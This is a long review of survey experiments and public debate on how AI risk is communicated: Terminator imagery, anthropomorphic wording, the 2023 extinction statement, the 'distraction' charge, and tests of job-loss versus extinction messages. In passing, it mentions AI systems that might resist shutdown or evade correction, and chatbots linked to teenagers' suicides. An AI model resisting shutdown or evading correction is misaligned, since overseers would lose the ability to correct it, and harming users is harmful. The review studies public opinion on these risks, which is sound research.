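The pictures alone made no significant difference. The texts had a small effect, with average support at 2.59 after the hopeful text and 2.41 after the frightening one. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read no extra text.

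Text and picture together mattered more. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful text beside the virtual assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the frightening text beside Skynet and Ultron. That gap overstates the effect of the pictures, because the text changed too and because the highest and lowest of sixteen groups would differ somewhat by chance. Even the least supportive group was slightly in favour of AI. A Terminator picture may strengthen a written warning, but there is little sign that it works as a warning by itself.

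Other critics, including the linguist Emily Bender, object to words such as "thinks", "decides" and "hallucinates", which journalists and companies often use to describe AI systems. They argue that these words lead readers to imagine a mind where there is none. If so, the words might also make people more afraid of losing control, or more likely to blame the machine instead of its makers.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this between January and May 2026. They recruited English speakers in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people.

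The main texts were neutral explanations of either language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest films and products). Each came in two versions with the same substance but different wording. One version of the language-model text stated that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other stated that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 read what the researchers called the Doomsday text, a set of unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks, one of which compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons.

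Hou and colleagues measured how much each person's answers changed, then compared the average change between the two versions. If worry about loss of control rose by 0.3 points after both, the wording would have had no effect. They analysed the results using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or too small to matter, rather than just failing to find one.

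| What people judged | Human-like wording, both technologies | Human-like wording, language models only | Doomsday text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Evidence against an effect | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| AI replacing human work, six questions combined | Evidence against an effect | Evidence against an effect | Evidence against a change |
| Developer's responsibility for harm | Evidence against an effect | Evidence against an effect | Evidence against a change |
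| User's responsibility for harm | Evidence against an effect | Inconclusive | Evidence against a change |
| AI system's own responsibility for harm | Evidence against an effect | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Value of safety testing | Evidence against an effect | Evidence against an effect | Less confidence |
| AI's effect on society | Evidence against an effect | Evidence against an effect | More negative |

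With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI would equal human teachers within 10 to 20 years. The researchers conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

This seriously undermines the claim that wording alone drives fear of AI. But the result on loss of control is less settled than the combined figure suggests. The evidence favoured no effect for recommendation systems but was inconclusive for language models, which more people have in mind when they worry about AI.

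The Doomsday results on safety testing and loss of control also need care, because the researchers asked different questions before and after reading and did not vary which set came first. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, and the shift there was very clear. The change of questions does not affect the main comparison, because readers of both versions answered the same ones. The Doomsday readers had no such comparison group, so the different questions could explain part of the change on safety testing, or the lack of a clear change on control.

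The experiment also did not include hostile machines. Saying that a chatbot "thinks" attributes a mind to it, and the Terminator framing adds a wish to do harm. Participants read for only one session, and Hou and colleagues say years of exposure might have a larger effect. Young and Carpenter's study left the same gap.

### Whether to use the comparison

Critics of the Terminator image say it gives AI the wrong body and the wrong motive. They are right about the body, but Skynet does not act from hatred in either of the first two films. Harris nonetheless described the Terminator scenario to Yudkowsky as one in which machines spontaneously become malicious.

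That mistake supports the critics' argument. If people who discuss AI for a living remember *The Terminator* as a story about hatred, much of the audience probably does too, and mentioning the film will bring that story to mind.

The next worry is that people think killer robots from the future are silly, so comparing AI risk to them makes the risk sound silly too. skluug suspects that this is the real reason most advocates reject the comparison, and calls doing so for that reason dishonest. In skluug's view, the first question is whether the resemblance exists, and it does in the parts that concern AI.

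skluug also thinks that denial fails as a tactic. Many people find the film silly largely because a machine in it tries to exterminate humanity. A speaker who says that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes a machine that might exterminate humanity, leaves listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. If the film leaves anything out, it is an AI far more intelligent than people, and a speaker who wants to stress that should say the real danger is worse.

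The argument from honesty is persuasive as far as it goes and doesn't depend on any survey, but the tactical claims need evidence. skluug, who admits having no relevant expertise, offers only Ord's example of the asteroid films. It suggests that fiction can help win support for dealing with a danger, but doesn't show that denying a resemblance confuses people. The critics have little evidence about ridicule either. Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI, and Young and Carpenter measured opposition to weapons, so neither study shows whether people found the warnings absurd. A direct test would give three groups the same technical argument, telling one that it resembles the film, another that it doesn't, and the third nothing about the film. It would then ask everyone what the argument was and whether they took it seriously.

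The last objection is that the picture distorts law. Some legal critics fear that audiences raised on stories about murderous computers will support pauses or licences that are hard to lift later, because people tend to stick with existing rules. The experimental evidence for this is limited. The name "killer robots" did not increase support for the campaign to ban the weapons, and the Terminator picture lowered support for AI, if at all, only alongside a frightening text.

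Those findings also count against skluug's hope that advocates can turn the fame of these stories into public concern about the real danger. If one more reminder of the film hardly frightens people, advocates won't recruit many supporters with it either. Reynolds raises the stronger legal worry that officials and campaigners who picture a walking robot will write rules for it and overlook the software that helps a person choose targets.

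Much depends on who uses the comparison. A speaker asked directly about the film can explain in a sentence or two that Skynet's resistance to shutdown is a real concern, while the time machine and the robot army are inventions. An editor who puts a metal skull above an article about targeting software can't make that distinction with a picture, and readers may expect a robot that the article never mentions.

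## The extinction statement of 2023 and the charge that it distracts

In the spring of 2023, some of the people who build AI began to warn publicly that it might end humanity. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Elon Musk signed the letter, which has since gathered 31,810 signatures.

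The letter's signatories asked about immediate harms as well as existential risk. Their first two questions were whether people should let machines spread propaganda and whether they should automate away every job. The other two were whether people should build minds that might replace humans and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The first work in the letter's notes is a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, although Bender dismisses warnings of extinction.

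In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, answered that people should recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and concentrate on today's problems. Scholars had already made much the same complaint about film-makers and journalists, but Mittelstadt and Wachter were directing it at a leading computer scientist.

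The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. In a single 22-word sentence, its signatories called for preventing human extinction by AI to be "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories at the launch. They included Hinton, his fellow researcher Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders at Meta had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

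The organisers kept the text short because they thought experts found it hard to voice their most serious concerns. Its brevity also let people sign who agreed on little else. But the statement gives no cause or remedy for the danger and doesn't mention immediate harms, which appear only in the press release. In it, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the world was already grappling with misuse and misinformation and also had to confront the threat to human existence.

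In November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the first of a series. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It acknowledges a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and possible problems of control, but never uses the word "extinction". It also calls issues including bias, privacy and fairness critically important. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech (UK government, 2023) that the summit had examined everything from bias and misinformation to losing control of AI completely.

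### The case against talking about doomsday

On the day the one-sentence statement came out, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. A month later the scientific journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has reprinted the editorial's two main reasons. One is that the picture of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build and control it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. Officials who spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" had already shown how fear of a machine can become a reason to build one.

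The editors also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. They wanted the British summit to invite researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes this demand disapprovingly and criticizes the editors for dismissing the larger danger without engaging with the arguments for it.

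Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Bender make a longer case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They point to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. Companies train their models on the work of artists and writers without paying them, and contractors label toxic material, which is often traumatic. Hanna and Bender accuse corporate laboratories of using unreliable research to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They say this resulted in toothless measures such as the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023.

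Even if most of these harms are real, extinction could still be a serious risk. To rule it out, Hanna and Bender need their further claim that language models understand nothing and cannot reason, which they say makes an all-powerful machine a fantasy. That claim has become harder to defend as the models have improved.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority? (2023)*, published the day after the statement, bases its argument on the difference between an important problem and an urgent one. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and the pandemic was not over. The essay argues that if the industry leaders who signed really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. This is a fair challenge to the executives, but it has less force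 against a signatory who expects the danger to come from later systems and wants to prepare in time.

The charge that extinction warnings serve the industry is hard to assess, because companies had interests on both sides. A firm that calls its product a possible threat to humanity also makes it sound extraordinarily powerful. But the pause letter called for new regulators, outside audits and liability for harm, none of which obviously benefits AI firms. Meta, also a large AI company, made the critics' argument. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions should not crowd out more immediate challenges.

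### A low bar for a big bang

Within a month of *Nature*'s editorial, the philosopher Huw Price and his co-author Connelly replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Price developed the argument alone in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Doctors in an emergency room treat many harmless chest pains as possible heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. Price thinks the same asymmetry puts the burden of proof on those who want to set existential risk aside.

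His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers questioned by the physicist Richard Feynman put the real risk closer to 1 in 100.

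Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude safety standard for AI. Even at that risk, a technology able to kill all eight billion people would have an expected death toll of 800.

One objection is that this reasoning would rule out almost anything, since someone can always imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. They are rough judgments rather than measured frequencies, but he points out that risk managers often have nothing better, and that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to rely on either. His reply depends on trusting those experts, and he accepts that there are major figures on both sides.

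Price's argument is a good reply to anyone who says the risk is too speculative to discuss, but it is much less helpful to a minister with a limited budget. The fact that little evidence is needed to justify investigating a danger doesn't settle how much to spend on it, or whether to halt a useful technology. Price acknowledges that money and time are finite and recommends dealing with near and distant risks together.

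Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on current problems could also help to prevent extinction. If a law gave outside auditors access to AI systems before release, the auditors could look for biased lending decisions and also for signs that a system evades correction. But a thorough audit for bias may reveal nothing about how the system responds to a shutdown order. Still, in October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice jointly called for AI licensing to address both present harms and emerging threats.

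### One hypothesis, two claims

The distraction hypothesis contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that individuals who read about extinction will then worry less about biased software or lost jobs. The second is that newspapers will cover immediate harms less, funders will give them less money, and legislatures will pass fewer laws to address them.

Either claim could be true without the other. If a parliament has time for only one AI bill, ministers may choose one on the most powerful models over one on hiring software, even though voters care about hiring as much as before. Voters could also lose interest in hiring software while the regulator responsible for it keeps its staff.

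Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* suggests how the distraction could happen. People and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society may concentrate on the same thing. This is plausible, but it doesn't show which subjects would get less attention. Attention to extinction might come at the expense of AI bias, or of something unrelated, such as football. It might even increase attention to AI bias, because people who become suspicious of a technology may start to notice its other faults. Part of the essay's own concern is that climate change, pandemics and nuclear war will get less attention.

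### Three experiments with headlines

The best test of the individual claim is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from the online platform Prolific, balanced the samples by ideology and gender, and let each person take part only once.

| Study | Date | Participants | Main ratings |
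|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the US | Capability |
| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the US | All three |

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the comparison.

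Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. They rated capability (how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it), likelihood (whether it would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Hoes and Gilardi added the likelihood and impact ratings after Study 1 because they realised the capability question might mix the two.

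The table shows how existential headlines changed the ratings. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, three or four p-values would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The adjusted p-values account for this.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p |
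|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
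| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised AI's perceived capability for existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or 6% to 7% of its range. The evidence on the ten-point scale was weaker. Most ratings for immediate harms also rose slightly, though only the rise in Study 1 was clearly more than chance. If the distraction hypothesis were right about individuals, those ratings should have fallen.

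The result that best supports the distraction charge is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, whose adjusted p-value only just misses the significance threshold. The fall did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one from each category. Its figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small fall but not with one of 0.42. However, Study 3 had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect that occurs only in Britain.

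Even a real fall in the ratings might not mean that people cared less. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may rate job losses a 7 instead of an 8 because the top of the scale now seems to stand for something worse, even though her view of unemployment hasn't changed.

Hoes and Gilardi also compared the two kinds of danger directly in Study 3, where people rated existential risks lower than immediate harms for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes this as greater worry about present risks. But none of the three main questions measured worry, which can differ from how likely people think a harm is. People also gave catastrophe, misinformation and AI's benefits similar ratings for impact, which is strange and suggests that a ten-point scale may be too coarse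 to compare them.

A more basic limit is that people can rate one danger higher on separate scales without rating another lower. The distraction hypothesis is about attention, which people may have to divide among dangers, so a ranking question tests it more directly. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings in their first two studies, but in the published article they judge the hypothesis by the ratings. Other researchers have since asked people to rank dangers and to compare messages about jobs and extinction.

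Everyone could already have heard the warnings, as in Young and Carpenter's study of killer robots, so showing them five headlines could test only the effect of one more reminder. The participants answered soon afterwards, and nobody knows how long the changes lasted. The control group also read nothing in place of the existential headlines. In a real newspaper, an article about extinction may take the space of one about wrongful arrests, so readers never learn about the arrests. Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that one more warning does not noticeably reduce concern about other harms, but they did not test whether editors, donors or legislators change their priorities.

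### Attention, money and law

An analysis from late 2023 looked for such changes in policy, Google searches, social media followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. Its writer works in AI governance and admits being closer to the people who worry about existential risk.

The strongest evidence that warnings about extinction did not crowd out immediate harms was President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October after months of such warnings. It addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. President Trump later rescinded the order, as *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) mentions.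 This ended its provisions on both bias and dangerous models.

The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national bodies were better placed to handle the other harms. That division of labour is reasonable unless those bodies neglect the other harms, in which case the summit's focus was a distraction.

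Grants to organisations that work on immediate harms continued after the warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying over what period. But foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect priorities from before the warnings. A few grants are also weak evidence of what the organisations would have received otherwise.

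The evidence from Google searches is weaker. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the spring of 2023, but so did interest in AI generally, and a subject can gain searches while losing its share of attention. In a statistical model meant to separate the two, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on searches for most topics. It seemed to reduce searches for copyright by 0.3 standard deviations (roughly a drop from the median to the 38th percentile) and searches for AI ethics by 0.1, and to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. The model assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which the writer concedes is false. Several of the critics, including Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during the period of warnings.

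Much larger counts of news coverage now exist. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to sort the negative effects the articles mentioned. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned at least one, 50.6% covered risks to society, such as job loss and political deception, 32.9% covered legal and rights issues, including privacy and discrimination, and 7.24% covered existential risks. An article could count in more than one category.

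That is about one article in fourteen, so extinction did not dominate these news outlets. Even if every such article had replaced one about immediate harms, most of the coverage of immediate harms would have remained. But Allaham and colleagues combined articles from the whole period, so their figures can't show whether coverage of bias fell when extinction became news. They could not collect most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls, and some of the newspapers that legislators read may be missing. A count of articles also doesn't show which ones led the front page. The model that sorted the articles put about 15% of a test sample into a clearly wrong category.

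Existential risks appeared most often in European and Middle Eastern outlets, at 9.0% of articles in each region, and least often in African ones. Right-leaning outlets mentioned them more than left-leaning ones, by 9.1% to 6.8%. In the American part of Allaham and colleagues' six-country study, right-leaning outlets also mentioned discrimination and toxic content more, in 36.1% of articles against 24.9% for left-leaning ones. If articles about extinction displaced articles about discrimination, right-leaning outlets should have mentioned discrimination less. But the two groups often covered different subjects. Right-leaning outlets complained of chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match. Right-leaning outlets also gave less coverage to social,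 economic and environmental harms, at 25.7% against 36.7%. Political outlook probably explains more of these differences than any competition between the two kinds of risk.

At least one prominent critic has withdrawn the charge. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the feared distraction had not occurred, either in personal opinion or in the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics had often helped each other since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

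In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender still accuses AI companies of pointing to a threat to humanity so that people overlook environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Evidence about budgets and headlines may never settle her dispute with Price, because they disagree about how large the danger is. If the chance of extinction were negligible, even one government roundtable on it would be a waste of time, but if it were 5%, devoting three out of four roundtables to it would be easy to defend.

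## Experiments on job-loss and extinction messages, 2024 to 2026

Hoes and Gilardi relied mainly on ratings, but a campaigner who can use only one message needs to know which warning people put first and whether it makes them act. Campaigners and academics have run several relevant tests since 2024, but most covered either the job-loss message or the extinction message, not both.

### The Seismic message test

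*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the main head-to-head comparison of messages. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to involve the public in AI risk, and for two partner organisations. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans through online panels to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

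The study used best-worst scaling. On each of 15 screens, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most compelling ("best") and the least compelling ("worst"). Each person saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average, and the whole sample saw each message about 3,500 times. A message's score is its "best" picks minus its "worst" picks. For example, a message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score +700, or +0.2 per showing. If everyone chose at random, each message would get about 875 picks of each kind and score about zero.

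The method stops people from calling everything important, but its scores are only relative. People pick one "best" and one "worst" message on every screen, so the balances always add up to zero. Some message would come last whether all 18 or none of them could move people to protest.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk came last. The abstract overstates this result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

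Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can greatly lower a theme's average. A message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality did so poorly that the mental health theme would have averaged zero without it. Different messages about extinction might also have done better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than the way they presented it.

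They want public pressure for AI regulation and believe the existential risk is real, so they had no obvious wish for the extinction message to come last. But they present the test as support for a strategy they already favoured, reaching people through everyday harms. Nobody in the test signed anything. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to those jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

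### Concern in five countries

Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on a Seismic survey from June 2025, which covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In various polls, around 60% are concerned about loss of control. People therefore report similar levels of concern when asked about each danger, and differences appear only when they have to choose between them. AI as a whole ranked low among people's concerns, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

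The survey also asked people to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposed statements. A statistical program sorted respondents into 20 groups with similar outlooks, and Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners begin with two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI eagerly but are twice as likely as average to think it could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", about 31 million, tend to be older and better off. They feel fairly safe at work and worry more about society, and 57% are concerned about AI decisions in warfare.

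A message about losing one's own job seems poorly suited to the World Guardians. The message test can't show whether this is true, because only Americans took part and Trippenbach and colleagues don't report the results for either group.

### Extinction warnings on their own

A message that ranks last of six can still have an effect. A master's student at Oxford tested only extinction warnings, in a study of 1,200 Americans who read one of three articles or none. All three explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it gets out of control. One article was fearful and described only the dangers, one was hopeful and stressed efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

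The fearful article most increased both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in some AI development. It cut the share who called the existential risk extremely low to a third of the control group's level, and raised the share who called it extremely high from 2% to 9%. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences among the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to believe that regulation would work, and the student's analysis suggests that this belief mattered at least as much as fear.

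The student warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the results. But all three articles raised support for regulation above the control group's level, which makes this the most reliable finding. An extinction warning can therefore increase support compared with reading nothing, even if it ranks last when compared with messages about jobs.

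Two other studies offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In a pilot by Wilson, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Participants were judging their own change of mind and could easily guess which answer the material favoured.

The other took place at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 by Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the talk. Their median estimate of how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent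 disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

The jump in the median overstates the talk's effect, because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one to the middle of the next. The average rose by only 6 percentage points, from about 51% to 57%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered it.

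The study had no control group, the speaker helped to write it, and the comparison leaves out half of the roughly 180 people present. Attendees had chosen to come to an event about human extinction, and 93% agreed beforehand that preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority. The survey shows that an hour of argument can shift the views of some interested people, at least immediately afterward. It is weak evidence about people with no interest in the book.

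### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail, and admit that applying them to AI is "inferential".

They first suggest that people push away reminders of their own death, an idea psychologists call terror management theory. But the children's theme came second even though it also brings death to mind. Focus group participants repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Weapons of mass destruction also ranked above existential risk. In the Oxford experiment, the fearful article made people less likely to dismiss the danger, the opposite of what the theory predicts, although readers found it less credible than the other articles.

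Their second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth and so don't see how quickly AI could become dangerous. This may be true, but underestimating growth would weaken warnings about future job losses in the same way, since those losses depend on the same progress. It therefore can't explain why one theme came first and the other last.

An experiment on jobs also casts doubt on the idea that people would be alarmed if they grasped how little time was left. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave Americans a text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. Some read that this would happen in 2026, others in 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date. ScienceBlog reports that among the 2,440 participants, support for policies such as retraining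 hardly changed, and the 2060 date, rather than the nearer ones, increased worry about job loss. The survey took place in March 2024, and many of those who read "2026" may not have believed it.

The last explanation is that people respond to what affects their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. It fits best, but not perfectly. People over 65 responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, though most people that age have stopped working, and people without children ranked the children's theme second. Trippenbach and colleagues suppose that older people are thinking of their grandchildren. Another possibility is that a message needs to be concrete, whoever it is about.

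In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim, who was a stranger to the reader, raised it more than those with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. If vividness explains the difference, the low score for existential risk may be partly due to how the messages were written, and better writing could raise it.

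Most people think extinction unlikely, which explains part of the result, but many who do expect it still don't put it first. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. Only about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 in 27) therefore put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else, so the belief made very little difference to how high voters ranked AI.

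Jain's title attributes this to indifference, but believers may instead think there is nothing they or their government could do. That would fit the Oxford experiment, in which people were more willing to support regulation if they thought it would work.

### Speeches about jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a speech about lost jobs makes people do more than they would without it, as it should if jobs are the best subject for a campaign. The experiment included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Each participant randomly received either no speech or one of three short speeches by an invented politician. The optimistic speech promised higher productivity and new jobs. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised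 to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two.

All participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave reasons. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches, or decline them all. Among participants given no speech, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows the change in percentage points after each speech.

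| Speech | Wanted intervention | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic speech persuaded people that governments should act, but did not make them noticeably more willing to act themselves. Given the margin of error, its effect on willingness to sign could be anywhere from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. Battiston and colleagues' subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is accurate for the other two speeches but too strong for this one.

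The optimistic speech mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, and the balanced speech mainly reduced support for the optimistic one. Neither speech attracted enough new signatures elsewhere to offset the loss. The speeches tended to soften people's existing views. For example, the pessimistic speech raised concern about jobs mostly among people who had been hopeful, and the optimistic speech reassured people who had been gloomy. The drop in willingness to sign came from people who had started without a clear opinion. These results give politicians little reason to expect such speeches to mobilize their supporters.

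The estimates also varied across the three countries. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 11 points in Italy, 6 in the United States and 3 in Germany, where the change could be due to chance. The optimistic speech lowered it by 6 points in the United States and had practically no effect in Italy. Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences by country, but the gap between Italy and Germany is larger than one would expect from the margins of error.

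The study's best feature is that it used real petitions. Almost 43% of the sample said they would sign one. At the end of the survey they received a link to the website, and 320 people signed, which is about 3% of the sample and roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would. Some of the gap is due to the procedure. The polling company did not allow the link to appear straight after the question, and signing meant leaving the survey and putting one's name to something in public, although campaigners face the same obstacles.

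Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the speeches the signers had read, so their findings about mobilisation concern what people said they would do. People did not follow through on fourteen out of fifteen of those promises. When 2,991 of the participants answered again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy views.

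### How the two results fit together

Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs beat the alternatives, while Battiston and colleagues found that a speech about jobs barely changed willingness to sign. Both findings can be true because best-worst scaling identifies the strongest of 18 messages but doesn't show whether even that message gets anyone to act.

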